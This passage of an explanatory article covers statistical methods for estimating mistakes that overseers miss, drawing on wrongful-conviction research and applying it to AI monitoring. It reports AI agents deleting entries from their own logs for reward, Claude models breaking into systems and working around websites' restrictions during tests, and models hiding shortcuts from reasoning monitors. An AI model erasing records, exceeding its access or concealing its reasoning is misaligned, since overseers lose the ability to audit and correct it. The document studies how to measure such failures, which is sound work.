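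The first three coefficients after $\beta_0$ describe how much each search finds, and the last three describe the dependence between each pair of searches. For mistakes that no search found, $i$, $j$ and $k$ are all zero, so the expected number of these mistakes is $e^{\beta_0}$. The analyst estimates the coefficients from the seven combinations in which at least one search found the mistake.

The model has no term for dependence among all three searches at once, because seven counts can determine only seven coefficients. Leaving that term out means assuming that the odds ratio between the first two searches is the same whether or not the third search found the mistake. The data can't test this assumption, because nobody has counted the mistakes that all three searches missed.

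The earlier example shows how this assumption can fail. Add a third search with the same chances, 50% for easy mistakes and 5% for hard ones:

| Searches that find the mistake | Expected number |
|---|---|
| All three | 12.5 |
| Each pair, but not the third | 13.0 |
| Each search alone | 21.5 |
| None | 184.0 |

Among the mistakes that the third search found, the odds ratio between the other two searches is about 1.6, so the model accounts for some dependence. It assumes the same odds ratio among the mistakes that the third search missed, where the true value is 5.2. The resulting estimate is 57 undiscovered mistakes, for a total of 173. This is better than 141 but still far below the true total of 300, even though the model fits all seven observed counts perfectly.

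With more searches, analysts can model more complicated kinds of dependence, but they must still assume something about the mistakes that every search missed. They also have to choose which terms to include in the model, and different choices can give quite different totals. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, a three-list study of killings, averaged over models to deal with this. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about which model is right, but it doesn't help if all of them are wrong.

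These choices have caused public disputes. After the British government published an estimate of modern slavery based on several lists, critics called the method unreliable for this purpose. Its defenders accused them of misunderstanding it, and the critics replied. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) cites all of these papers.

### Assuming a limit on the dependence

Instead of assuming independence, an analyst can state how strong the dependence might be and report a range. With two searches, the number of undiscovered mistakes is the Lincoln-Petersen figure multiplied by the odds ratio. In the first example that figure was 40, so the total depends on the odds ratio as follows:

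| Odds ratio between the searches | Undiscovered mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 |
| 5 | 200 | 280 |

An analyst who assumes an odds ratio between 1 and 2 would report 120 to 160 mistakes, before allowing for sampling error. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops intervals from a similar assumption.

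The range can miss the true total if the assumed limit on the odds ratio is too low. In the example with easy and hard mistakes, the odds ratio between the two searches is 4.4, so an analyst who assumed it was at most 2 would report no more than about 188 mistakes when there were 300. Still, stating a limit is more honest than silently assuming that the odds ratio is exactly 1, because others can question a stated limit.

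### Agent actions that no log recorded

Searching the logs cannot find a bad action that the logs never recorded. The first known use of the method to count such actions was in November 2026. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) had two programs replay recorded sessions of AI agents, with 316 to 353 actions in each run. A separate ledger held the true number, which the estimator did not use.

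The estimator used three incomplete records: the programs' own activity logs, the access logs of the servers that received the actions, and the state of the system at the end. In the main experiment, Theodoro created gaps in both sets of logs by shutting down their relays for 15 to 45 seconds. The end state was incomplete because later actions had overwritten or undone about two fifths of the work. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were in none of the three records.

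The estimate used the two-list formula, with actions that appeared in either set of logs as one list and actions visible in the end state as the other. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, most of which occurred while the laptop running the experiment was asleep or on battery power. If the excluded runs count as failures, the figure is 269 of 300, or 89.7%, which is too low to show that the method met the 90% target set in advance.

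Counting those runs as failures is probably too harsh. Twenty of them left complete records, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those. The estimate was typically off by about 4 actions, while a plain count of everything in the three records was typically 22 too low.

Without the end state, however, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. The two sets of logs had lost many of the same actions in the same outage. Most of the surviving actions appeared in both, so the overlap made the logs look nearly complete.

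Theodoro concludes that the count can be relied on only under six conditions. Much of the evidence comes from four earlier studies, which removed entries from complete logs of live agents and checked how often the 95% interval still held the true count:

| Condition | Share of intervals that held the true count when it failed |
|---|---|
| No reliable counter numbers every action | Not applicable; where such a counter exists, reading it is better than estimating |
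| Analysts can match records of the same action exactly | 89% in one environment and 40% in another, against 95% in both with exact matching |
| At least two logs list every action separately, and no log loses a whole batch at once | 76% when the agent used scripts whose steps no log listed; 47% when logs lost a script's steps together |
| One record is of a different kind from the others | 4% (the 10 of 277 runs above) |
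| Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as all the others | 19% when the loss was a fifth higher for actions that the end state could not show |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% when the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time |

An auditor could not have recognized these failures from the output alone. In the 19% case, the intervals were barely wider than usual. They were several times wider when the agent used unlisted scripts, but an auditor with no other intervals for comparison would not know that. An auditor therefore has to check the conditions by examining how the system produces and stores its logs.

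The fifth condition is the hardest to establish. It roughly held in the main experiment, where the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both sets of logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest. In half of the runs, the odds ratio between the logs and the end state was between 0.83 and 1.29, which is close to independence. The condition held partly because the sessions started at different times, so an outage hit some near the beginning and others near the end. If all the sessions had started together, the estimate could have been much worse.

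The main experiment also used only one setup, and nobody in it tried to hide anything. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward. An agent that removed the records of its worst actions would probably violate the fifth condition.

Theodoro counts actions, not mistakes, so applying these conditions to an overseer's mistakes extends that work. Like the two sets of logs that shared an outage, two AI reviewers who read the same transcripts will both miss anything the transcripts leave out. Users' complaints, or a check of what the agent actually changed, would provide a different kind of record. But the mistakes that both reviewers overlook are presumably subtle, and users are likely to overlook many of them too. The fifth condition would then fail, and the estimate would be too low.

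### AI reviewers as separate searches

Theodoro briefly describes two other projects from 2026 that come closer to counting mistakes. Hirashima used capture-recapture to estimate how complete a security audit by language models was, treating each of several "lenses" on the same web application as a separate search. Kansal used capture-recapture to count label errors in a dataset, with language models as judges.

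Kansal's intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a raw count. This is discouraging, though a wide interval at least shows how little the overlap reveals about undiscovered mistakes.

The main difficulty with Hirashima's approach is knowing which way the bias goes. Lenses that concentrate on different kinds of vulnerability will overlap too little, making the audit look less complete than it is. If every lens uses the same model, the lenses may all miss the same vulnerabilities, and the audit will look more complete than it is. Both effects can occur at once. Using different models may reduce the second effect, but different models also tend to share errors, so it would be unwise to assume that they miss vulnerabilities independently.

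### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results that effectively compare two searches, although neither company presented them as capture-recapture. In both cases, one search found everything the other found, so the formula gives an estimate of zero undiscovered mistakes.

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents its employees use. The company said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that people might have missed. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions over about five months.

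If the monitor flagged all $n_2$ cases that employees reported, then $m$ equals $n_2$ and the estimated total is $n_1$, the number of genuine cases the monitor found, which taken literally implies that the monitor missed none.

The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of reports. Even if the reported cases were typical of all misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on the monitor's miss rate would be 26% with 10 matches out of 10, and 3% with 100 out of 100.

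More importantly, the reported cases are probably not typical. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, objects that the comparison reveals little if employees catch only obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 obvious cases and 200 subtle ones. Employees report 30 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, while the monitor catches all of the obvious cases and a fifth of the subtle ones. The monitor has flagged all 30 reported cases and found 140 cases overall, so the formula gives a total of 140. The true total is 300, and the monitor has missed 160.

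OpenAI's monitor matched every report even though it was selective. Only about 1,000 conversations led to an alert of moderate severity, and even the most common kinds of misbehaviour each made up less than 1% of traffic. A monitor this selective would be very unlikely to match many reports by luck, so it probably catches the sort of behaviour that employees notice. OpenAI acknowledged that the match does not rule out subtler cases, and that it could not yet confidently measure how many the monitor misses in real traffic.

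### Anthropic's second scan

Anthropic's wider scan of its transcripts found the four known break-ins by Claude models again and no others as severe. If the known incidents are one list and the scan's results are the other, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $m$ are all 4, and both Lincoln-Petersen and Chapman give a total of 4.

Four matches are weak evidence even under ideal conditions. A scan that finds only 47% of incidents would have about a 5% chance of finding all four, so the result can't rule out that the scan misses half of them.

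Anthropic already knew about the four incidents, so finding them again is a useful check that the scan works, but not an independent discovery. If Anthropic had adjusted the scan until it found all four, the overlap would be complete no matter how many other incidents it missed.

The four incidents are also very similar. According to Anthropic, all of them happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, and each time the model was told it had no internet access when it did. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A scan that finds a day-long attack on a real company may still miss a single harmful command in an otherwise ordinary session.

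The scan covered many other kinds of tests and training runs and found no long attacks of this sort there. It would probably have found some if they had been common. This absence is more informative than the overlap, and it supports the view that few similar incidents remain in the transcripts that Anthropic searched.

The estimate of four severe incidents does not cover milder behaviour, which Anthropic's statement excluded, and it is compatible with any number of milder incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use.

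## Correcting for which decisions get checked

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between searches to estimate how likely people were to find each mistake. A company that knows how likely its reviewers were to check each decision can correct for uneven checking directly. The correction is simple, but it fails for decisions that nobody could have checked. Much of the dispute about wrongful conviction rates is about what to assume in such cases.

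### How the overseer's decision affects the checking

Reviewers usually look at the actions an overseer flagged, because somebody has to decide whether they should go ahead. An action the overseer passed runs, and nobody has a particular reason to look at it again. Whether a decision gets checked also depends on the case, because only some mistakes bring complaints and only some leave evidence reviewers can examine.

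In medicine this problem is called verification bias. Doctors often order a biopsy after a positive test but rarely after a negative one. Most confirmed cases are therefore ones the test detected, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. They took the disease rate among the few patients who had a biopsy after a negative test and applied it to everyone with a negative test. This is valid if, among patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to biopsy was unrelated to who was ill.

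Economists and computer scientists study a related problem called "selective labels", a name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The problem arises when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have fled. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York judges with an algorithm. The comparison had to account for this problem because the judges had jailed some defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody could observe what those defendants would have done. Similarly, when an overseer blocks an action, nobody sees what harm it would have done.

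*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) relies on courts assigning cases almost at random to judges who differ in leniency. It measures misconduct among the people each judge released and extrapolates to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Suppose a strict reviewer passes 90% of an AI system's actions and 1% of those turn out to be bad, while a lenient reviewer passes 95% and 1.5% of those turn out to be bad. A straight line through these points implies that 2% of all actions are bad. The strict reviewer passed bad actions equal to 0.9% of all actions (1% of 90%), which is a miss rate of 45%.

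This method fills in the missing outcomes of blocked actions, but it relies on bad actions coming to light after someone passes them. Courts generally know when a defendant fails to appear, but companies often don't know when a passed action was bad, so the medical version of the problem matters more for most overseers.

Tests of AI models can also have verification bias. Suppose a model attempts 50 research calculations in physics, and the examiners recheck only the answers that differ from the human solutions. If some of those solutions turn out to be mistaken, the model's score goes up. This rechecking can never lower the score, because a wrong answer that matches a mistaken human solution isn't rechecked and still counts as right.

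For calculations like these the bias is probably small, because two people or models who make different mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong formula. But an overseer has only two verdicts to choose from, so whenever it and the answer key are both wrong about an item, they agree. Suppose an overseer is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test items and the answer key is wrong on 50. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on about 5 items, and rechecking every disagreement will reveal 95 of the overseer's 100 mistakes. If both tend to be wrong on the same subtle items, and they share 40 mistakes, rechecking will reveal only 60.

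### Weighting each mistake by its chance of a check

Suppose reviewers in the running example recheck all 2,790 flagged actions and a random 1% of the 197,210 passed ones:

| | Checked | Bad actions found | Weight | Estimated bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,790 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Passed | 1,972 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Without weights, the estimated miss rate is 2/802, or 0.25%. But each passed action had only a 1 in 100 chance of being checked, so each miss the reviewers found stands for about 100. With weights, the estimate is 200/1,000, or 20%, which is correct.

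This method is called inverse probability weighting. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that reviewers check item $i$, the estimate is

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{bad items found among passed}} 1/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{all bad items found}} 1/\pi_i}$$

Begg and Greenes's correction gives the same answer here, since 2/1,972 of 197,210 is also 200.

Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of random error. With only two misses found, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 3% to 47%. If a reviewer wrongly condemned a single acceptable action, the estimate would rise from 20% to 27%. Narrowing the interval requires a larger or better-designed audit sample.

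If the chance of a check also depends on the case, the weights must use each case's own chance. Suppose users complained about 2,210 of the passed actions, including 60 of the 200 bad ones. Reviewers check half of the actions with complaints and find 30 misses, then check 5% of the other 195,000 and find 7. Dividing each count by its group's check rate gives 30/0.5 + 7/0.05 = 200 missed errors. Treating the 10,855 checked actions as one random sample would give about 672, for a miss rate of 46% instead of 20%.

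The probabilities must also be right. If reviewers choose which passed actions to check and are good at spotting bad ones, they may check 2% of the bad actions while checking 1% overall. They would then find 4 misses, and weighting each by 100 would give an estimate of 400 misses and a miss rate of 33%. No calculation on the recorded data can reveal this error, because the data don't include the reviewers' hunches.

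Weights can also go out of date when the AI system changes. Suppose an overseer reads a model's written reasoning and catches every shortcut mentioned there but no others. If the model leaves 10% of its shortcuts unmentioned, 100 caught shortcuts mean it took about 111 in total.

Now suppose developers start penalising the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, and the share of shortcuts it leaves unmentioned rises to 40%. Catching 100 shortcuts would then imply a total of about 167. An analyst who kept using the old weight would underestimate the total by a third. The analyst can't tell from the reasoning alone how many shortcuts go unmentioned, so updating the weight requires another kind of check, at least on a sample.

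### Decisions that nobody could have checked

Weighting cannot correct for decisions that had no chance of being checked. Suppose 20,000 of the passed actions took place in private sessions that reviewers are not allowed to read, and a weighted sample of the other 177,210 implies 180 missed errors. The data contain no information about missed errors in the private sessions.

One response is to calculate worst-case bounds, an approach the economist Charles Manski developed. The miss rate is 180/980, or 18%, if none of the 20,000 actions was bad, and 20,180/20,980, or 96%, if all of them were. Every value in between is consistent with the data.

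Because bad actions are so rare, even a small gap in coverage matters. If reviewers could not check 200 passed actions, about 0.1% of the total, and the rest contained 200 missed errors, the upper bound would still be 33%.

It is very unlikely that all 20,000 private actions were bad, and a modest assumption narrows the range a lot. If the error share in private sessions is at most five times the share elsewhere, those sessions contain at most about 102 missed errors, and the miss rate is between 18% and 26%. Readers who think a factor of five is too low can use a higher one.

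An analyst can also leave out the private sessions and report a miss rate only for the others. That figure is easier to defend, but people will be tempted to apply it to the private sessions too.

### Capital rape-murders with testable DNA

In *Innocents Convicted*, Risinger (2007) restricted his estimate in this way, considering only people sentenced to death in the United States from 1982 through 1989 for murders that involved rape. DNA testing did not exist when most of these cases went to trial, but it could later show whether the convicted man was the source of the semen.

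Zalman and Norris set out his arithmetic. DNA had exonerated 11 people in this group, which Risinger reduced to 10.5 in case one of the exonerations was mistaken. There were 2,235 death sentences in the period, and a sample of 406 suggested that 21.45% of them, or about 479, were for rape-murder. Records from the Innocence Project, which seeks DNA tests for prisoners, suggested that a third of such cases would have no usable DNA. That left 319 cases:

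$$\frac{10.5}{2{,}235 \times 0.2145 \times 2/3} = \frac{10.5}{319} = 3.3\%$$

Removing a third of the denominator is equivalent to weighting each exoneration by 1.5. The result therefore applies to all 479 cases if DNA survival was unrelated to innocence, which seems plausible.

Risinger treated 3.3% as a minimum because DNA testing may not have cleared every innocent person. After looking at the other cases in his sample, he put the likely maximum at 5%. The 3.3% is based on only 11 exonerations, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 6.2%. Reassuringly, Gross and colleagues later used a different method and estimated a similar rate, 4.1%, for all death sentences.

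He also warned against applying the figure to crime in general, because error rates probably differ between kinds of crime. A similar error rate for an AI overseer might cover only changes to code with thorough automated tests. It could be accurate for those changes and still be a poor guide to the overseer's performance on emails or research summaries.

### Virginia's archived evidence

Risinger's numerator still depended on prisoners and lawyers who sought DNA tests. In Virginia, an accident of record-keeping made it possible to test old cases whether or not anyone had protested.

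From 1973 to 1987, Mary Jane Burton, an analyst at the state's forensic laboratory, and several colleagues she had trained taped or stapled swabs and pieces of stained clothing into their case files. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, the files were rediscovered decades later and led to several exonerations, and Governor Mark Warner then ordered much wider testing in 2005. The National Institute of Justice's *Research on DNA's Role in Uncovering Wrongful Convictions* (2012) describes the resulting sample of 634 homicide and sexual assault cases, with 715 convicted people.

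*Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012) analysed the results. Fewer than 10% of the tests were conclusive for killings that did not involve a sexual assault, so the useful evidence comes from the 422 sexual assault convictions. In 227 of these, the test could show whether the DNA came from the convicted person. In 33 of the 227, it did not, and the other evidence in the file also supported exoneration.

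The rate depends on what one assumes about the 195 convictions without a clear result:

| Share of the 195 that a clear result would have undermined | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33/422 | 8% |
| The same share as among the 227 | 33/227 | 15% |
| All | 228/422 | 54% |

Roman and colleagues reported the 8% and the 15% and suggested that the true rate lay between them. The 8% is a lower bound even if all 195 were guilty, provided that the 33 were innocent. But 15% is not an upper bound, because the 195 could include a higher share of innocent people than the 227. If most tests failed because the samples were old or small, which has little to do with guilt, the best estimate would be close to 15%.

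The forensic files were also incomplete. The researchers acknowledged that evidence outside the files might still point to guilt, though they expected this to be relatively rare, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *What Percent of Convictions Are Mistaken?* (2012). A follow-up study by Walsh and colleagues (2017) therefore collected records from more than 50 Virginia circuit courts, according to its data description, *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions, Virginia, 1973-1987*. The study found that 29 of 231 convictions with a clear result, or 12.6%, were probably wrongful. Inverse probability weighting lowered this estimate to 11.6%.

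Such a small change suggests that the recorded differences between cases with and without a clear result mattered little, but it doesn't rule out an effect from differences that nobody recorded. Walsh and colleagues suggested that 11.6% might be an upper bound on the rate for the whole sample, but that also depends on the cases without a clear result.

Cassell doubts that the files were a fair sample. Police may have sent evidence to Burton mainly in contested cases, and she may have kept clippings only when she expected to testify. Her colleagues' surviving files may likewise come from their most disputed cases. If so, the rate among all sexual assault convictions would be lower. He offers no evidence of such selection, but the study can't rule it out.

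His objection to the follow-up study is more concrete. The study added five exonerations for which the first study had no laboratory file. These cases entered the sample because the people had been exonerated, while convictions with neither a file nor an exoneration were left out. This flaw is real, but its effect is modest. If all five cases are among the 29, removing them gives 24/226, or 10.6%.

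Cassell also complains that outsiders can't check the findings, because the study uses pseudonyms for almost all of the cases. He asked for the names, but the researchers' data agreement did not allow them to release any. On the other hand, he points out that the sample apparently included guilty pleas, so the rate among contested trials could be higher than the study's figure.

Even a rate of 8% would be remarkable, but it describes sexual assault convictions that predate DNA testing and in which biological evidence had reached a laboratory. Many of today's felony convictions involve neither a stranger nor any biological evidence.

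### From rape-murder to all violent crime

Cassell tried to extend Risinger's figure to all violent crime. He first estimated the error rate at trial:

| Step | Reason | Error rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start from Risinger's likely maximum | It allows for errors that DNA did not expose | 5% |
| Subtract 3.3 points | DNA testing before trial would now prevent those errors | 1.7% |
| Round up | A jury might still convict despite a DNA test | 2% |
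| Take a quarter | The conditions for convicting the wrong person exist in at most about 25% of violent crime cases | 0.5% |

The last step reflects what typical violent crimes are like. About three quarters of arrests for violent crime are for aggravated assault, and the victim can often name the attacker. Strangers committed about 21% of homicides and 39% of violent crimes overall. After a bar fight, or a killing that the defendant says was self-defence, nobody may dispute who did it. Cassell counts only convictions of the wrong person or for a crime that never happened, so his rate excludes cases where a jury wrongly rejects a claim of self-defence.

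He then allowed for guilty pleas, which account for about 95% of convictions. Of the exonerations in the National Registry, 17% involved guilty pleas, which he raised to 20% as a precaution. If the other 80% of wrongful convictions come from the 5% of cases that go to trial, the overall rate is

$$\frac{0.5\% \times 5\%}{80\%} \approx 0.031\%$$

Cassell halved and doubled this to get a range of 0.016% to 0.062%, which includes Scalia's 0.027%.

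Thomas, in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* (2018), objected to several steps. He agreed that courts have become more accurate but saw no way to measure by how much. He also pointed out that most cases have no DNA to test. This is a serious problem for the subtraction, because Cassell removes the errors that DNA testing would prevent in rape-murders and then applies the remainder to assaults and robberies, which usually have no DNA to test.

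Thomas also questioned the emphasis on assault, which accounts for only about 4% of exonerations. Cassell, in *Jurisdiction-Specific Wrongful Conviction Rate Estimates* (2018), replied that assault is by far the most common violent crime, so it must weigh heavily in any average. Cassell is right about the weighting, but the 4% is weak evidence for either side. It could be low because assault convictions are rarely wrong, or because few people investigate them.

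The estimate depends even more on the share of wrongful convictions that come from guilty pleas. Cassell takes this from known exonerations, although people who plead guilty have much more trouble getting anyone to review their cases. The share has also changed with the search. It was 4.5% in an early collection of about 200 DNA exonerations and about 15% in the National Registry by 2015, partly because of the drug cases in Harris County, Texas, where the laboratory kept testing after the pleas. Changing only this assumption has a large effect:

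| Share of wrongful convictions that come from guilty pleas | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.031% |
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 0.125% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

In the last row, people who plead guilty are innocent as often as people convicted at trial. That seems unlikely, since innocent defendants are more reluctant to plead guilty. But we can't determine from the exoneration data which of the other rows is closest to the truth.

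### Innocence claims in North Carolina

Thomas preferred to start from people who say they are innocent. North Carolina has a state commission that investigates such claims, and it closed 1,946 of them from 2007 through 2016. About 160,000 people served time in the state's prisons for felonies in that period.

The commission's work led to ten exonerations. If those were the only innocent prisoners, the rate would be 0.006%. If every claimant was innocent and every innocent prisoner filed a claim, it would be 1.2%. Thomas narrowed this range with a series of assumptions, and Cassell recalculated the result with his own:

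| | Thomas | Cassell |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of complete innocence | 1,500 | 1,338 |
| Share of these claimants assumed innocent | 25% | 10% |
| Innocent claimants | 375 | 133 |
| Innocent people, if 90% of them file a claim | 417 | 147 |
| Convicted people | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| Wrongful conviction rate | 0.26% | 0.045% |

Thomas and Cassell both started by removing the 23% of claims that were purely procedural or did not assert complete innocence. Cassell also removed most of the claimants who never returned the commission's questionnaire, since he thought few of them were innocent. Thomas halved and doubled his result to get a range of 0.125% to 0.5%, while Cassell's range is 0.023% to 0.09%.

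Thomas estimated the share of claimants who are innocent from the figures of two organisations elsewhere. At the Innocence Project in New York, DNA tests confirmed the guilt of 50% of the people who sought them, cleared 33% and were inconclusive for 17%. The director of a similar project in Ohio estimated that 50% were guilty, 5% were innocent and 45% were inconclusive. Thomas divided the inconclusive cases in proportion to the others, which raised the guilty share to 60% in New York and about 90% in Ohio, and then averaged the two.

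Cassell preferred the Ohio figure because Ohio, like North Carolina, accepts claims without DNA evidence, and guilty prisoners have little to lose by making such claims. Thomas replied that the Ohio figure was an impression, while New York's came from careful records. Both have a point. Depending on how many of the prisoners in the inconclusive cases are innocent, the innocent share is 33% to 50% in New York and 5% to 50% in Ohio. Applying a range of 5% to 50% to Thomas's 1,500 claimants gives a rate among prisoners of about 0.05% to 0.5%.

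Cassell doubled the denominator because people who were never sent to prison can also file a claim. Thomas looked up 26 exonerations in North Carolina that began with claims from this period. Only two of the claims came from people outside prison, both of whom had already served long sentences. People who never went to prison have little reason to file, so the innocent people among them will hardly ever appear in the numerator. Including them in the denominator repeats the mistake in Scalia's calculation. With 160,000 prisoners in the denominator, Cassell's other assumptions give 0.09%.

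Cassell also objected that more than 95% of Thomas's 417 innocent people are assumed rather than proven. That is true, but 137 of his own 147, or 93%, are assumed too. In any estimate that allows for undiscovered mistakes, most of the people counted will be ones nobody has identified.

The error rate at trial can be high even when the overall rate is low. Thomas calculated that if 0.05% of guilty pleas in North Carolina were false, about 343 of his 417 innocent prisoners would have been convicted at trial. That would make 3.4% of the roughly 10,000 trial convictions wrong, almost the same as Risinger's figure. An AI overseer could likewise have a very low error rate overall while passing many bad items among the few difficult ones.

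### Cassell's estimate for Utah

Cassell made a third estimate for Utah, his home state. He counted about 15 proven or seriously alleged wrongful convictions over 30 years, or one every two years. With about 6,000 convictions a year, this is a rate of 0.0083%. He multiplied the rate by four to allow for undiscovered cases, which gave 0.033%. He took the overlap between his three ranges as support for all of them.

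Multiplying by four assumes that a quarter of Utah's wrongful convictions have come to light. This seems too optimistic, since the estimate by Gross and colleagues implies that only about 38% come to light even among death sentences, which receive far more scrutiny. It also conflicts with Cassell's own estimate for North Carolina, in which ten of 147 innocent people, or about 7%, were exonerated.

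If the discovery probability in Utah were also 7%, the rate there would be about 0.12%, or 0.06% counting only the seven cases that Cassell considers proven. The comparison is rough, because the North Carolina figure covers ten years of one commission's work, while the Utah cases surfaced over three decades by several routes. Still, his estimates for the two states agree only because he assumes very different discovery probabilities. Zalman and Norris criticise estimates of this kind for false precision. The criticism also applies to Thomas's figure, though he at least began with a count of everyone who had asked for a check.

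## Inferring errors from disagreement and later outcomes

The estimates so far all start from confirmed mistakes. Sometimes there are none, because nobody can establish the truth about individual cases. An analyst can still learn something about the error rate from how often two judges of the same cases disagree, from what happens after the decision, or from people who know what they themselves did.

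### Judges who disagree with juries

If a judge and a jury hear the same case and disagree about whether the defendant is guilty, one of them is wrong. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used this to estimate how often American juries make mistakes. The National Center for State Courts had collected data on 290 criminal trials in four metropolitan areas in 2000 and 2001, and had asked the judges how they would have decided without a jury:

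| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would convict | 17.6% | 64.1% |

Judges and juries disagreed in 23.1% of the trials, so their error rates must add up to at least 23.1%, an average of at least 11.6% each. Any trials in which both were wrong would raise this average, but they look the same as trials in which both were right.

Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

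$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With an agreement rate $a$ of 76.9%, juries are right about 87% of the time. A larger survey from the 1950s, covering more than 3,500 trials, gives an accuracy of 89%. The equation also has a second solution, in which juries are right only 13% of the time. The agreement rate is consistent with both solutions, and Spencer chose the higher one.

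He considers 87% optimistic because judge and jury see the same evidence, and a convincing liar can fool them both. Jury accuracy falls to 82% if shared errors raise the agreement rate by 6.5 points, and to 78% if they raise it by 11.5 points. Accuracy is also 82% if errors are independent but judges are 10 points more accurate than juries. The 290 trials were not a representative sample, since the survey chose two of the four areas for their high rates of hung juries.

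Another drawback of the formula for an AI overseer is that it gives only overall accuracy. Two independent overseers with the running example's error rates would agree on 97.9% of actions, and the formula would correctly estimate each one's accuracy at 98.9%, but an overseer that approved everything would be more accurate.

### Separating missed errors from false alarms

Latent-class models estimate the two kinds of error separately. They treat the ground truth as a hidden variable and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Suppose two overseers judge the same items and their errors are independent. Write $b$ for the share of items that are bad, $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the miss rates, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the false alarm rates. Then

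$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{both flag}) &= b(1-m_1)(1-m_2) + (1-b)f_1f_2 \\
P(\text{only the first flags}) &= b(1-m_1)m_2 + (1-b)f_1(1-f_2) \\
P(\text{only the second flags}) &= b\,m_1(1-m_2) + (1-b)(1-f_1)f_2 \\
P(\text{neither flags}) &= b\,m_1m_2 + (1-b)(1-f_1)(1-f_2)
\end{aligned}$$

The four probabilities add up to 1, so they give only three independent equations for five unknowns. Many combinations of error rates fit the data equally well.

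Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using two populations with different shares of bad items. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its own share of bad items. That makes six equations for six unknowns. A second solution remains, with the bad and acceptable items swapped. The analyst can exclude it by assuming that bad items are more likely to be flagged than acceptable ones.

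Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The sanatorium study had also tried both tests on 362 patients with tuberculosis proved by laboratory culture, and they missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The model's estimates agree well with these figures, even though two skin tests might easily fail on the same people. This comparison doesn't check the estimates of false alarms.

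A company could use two departments as its two populations. Using ordinary traffic and a set of synthetic attacks would probably violate the assumption of equal error rates, even though their shares of bad items would differ greatly. Anthropic's classifier missed a much smaller share of synthetic attacks than of real dangerous actions.

With a third overseer, one population is enough. Three verdicts have eight possible combinations, which give seven equations for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene published the standard way to fit such models in 1979. Their method starts with a rough guess about which items are bad, such as the majority vote. It estimates each overseer's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is bad, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. In the running example, with three independent overseers,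 an action flagged by two of them has an 87% chance of being bad, and an action flagged by only one has a 1.6% chance.

Spencer had just two verdicts per case and one set of trials, so he added the judges' and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. His preferred model gives these estimates for the juries:

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who were innocent | 28% | 4 points |
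| Innocent defendants whom the jury convicted | 25% | 7 points |
| Guilty defendants whom the jury acquitted | 14% | 3 points |
| Convicted defendants who were innocent | 10% | 3 points |

The 25% corresponds to an overseer's false alarm rate, which exoneration data cannot provide. But the estimate depends heavily on the model. A simpler version, in which the evidence ratings carried no information about guilt beyond that in the verdicts, gave 6%. Spencer rejected that version because it fit the data significantly worse.

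The hidden variable may also differ from the truth, because the model infers it from what the judges agree on. If judge and jury both acquit a guilty defendant because the evidence is weak, the model will tend to count the defendant as innocent. Likewise, if every overseer applies the same flawed policy, the model will treat that policy as correct.

### How shared mistakes disappear

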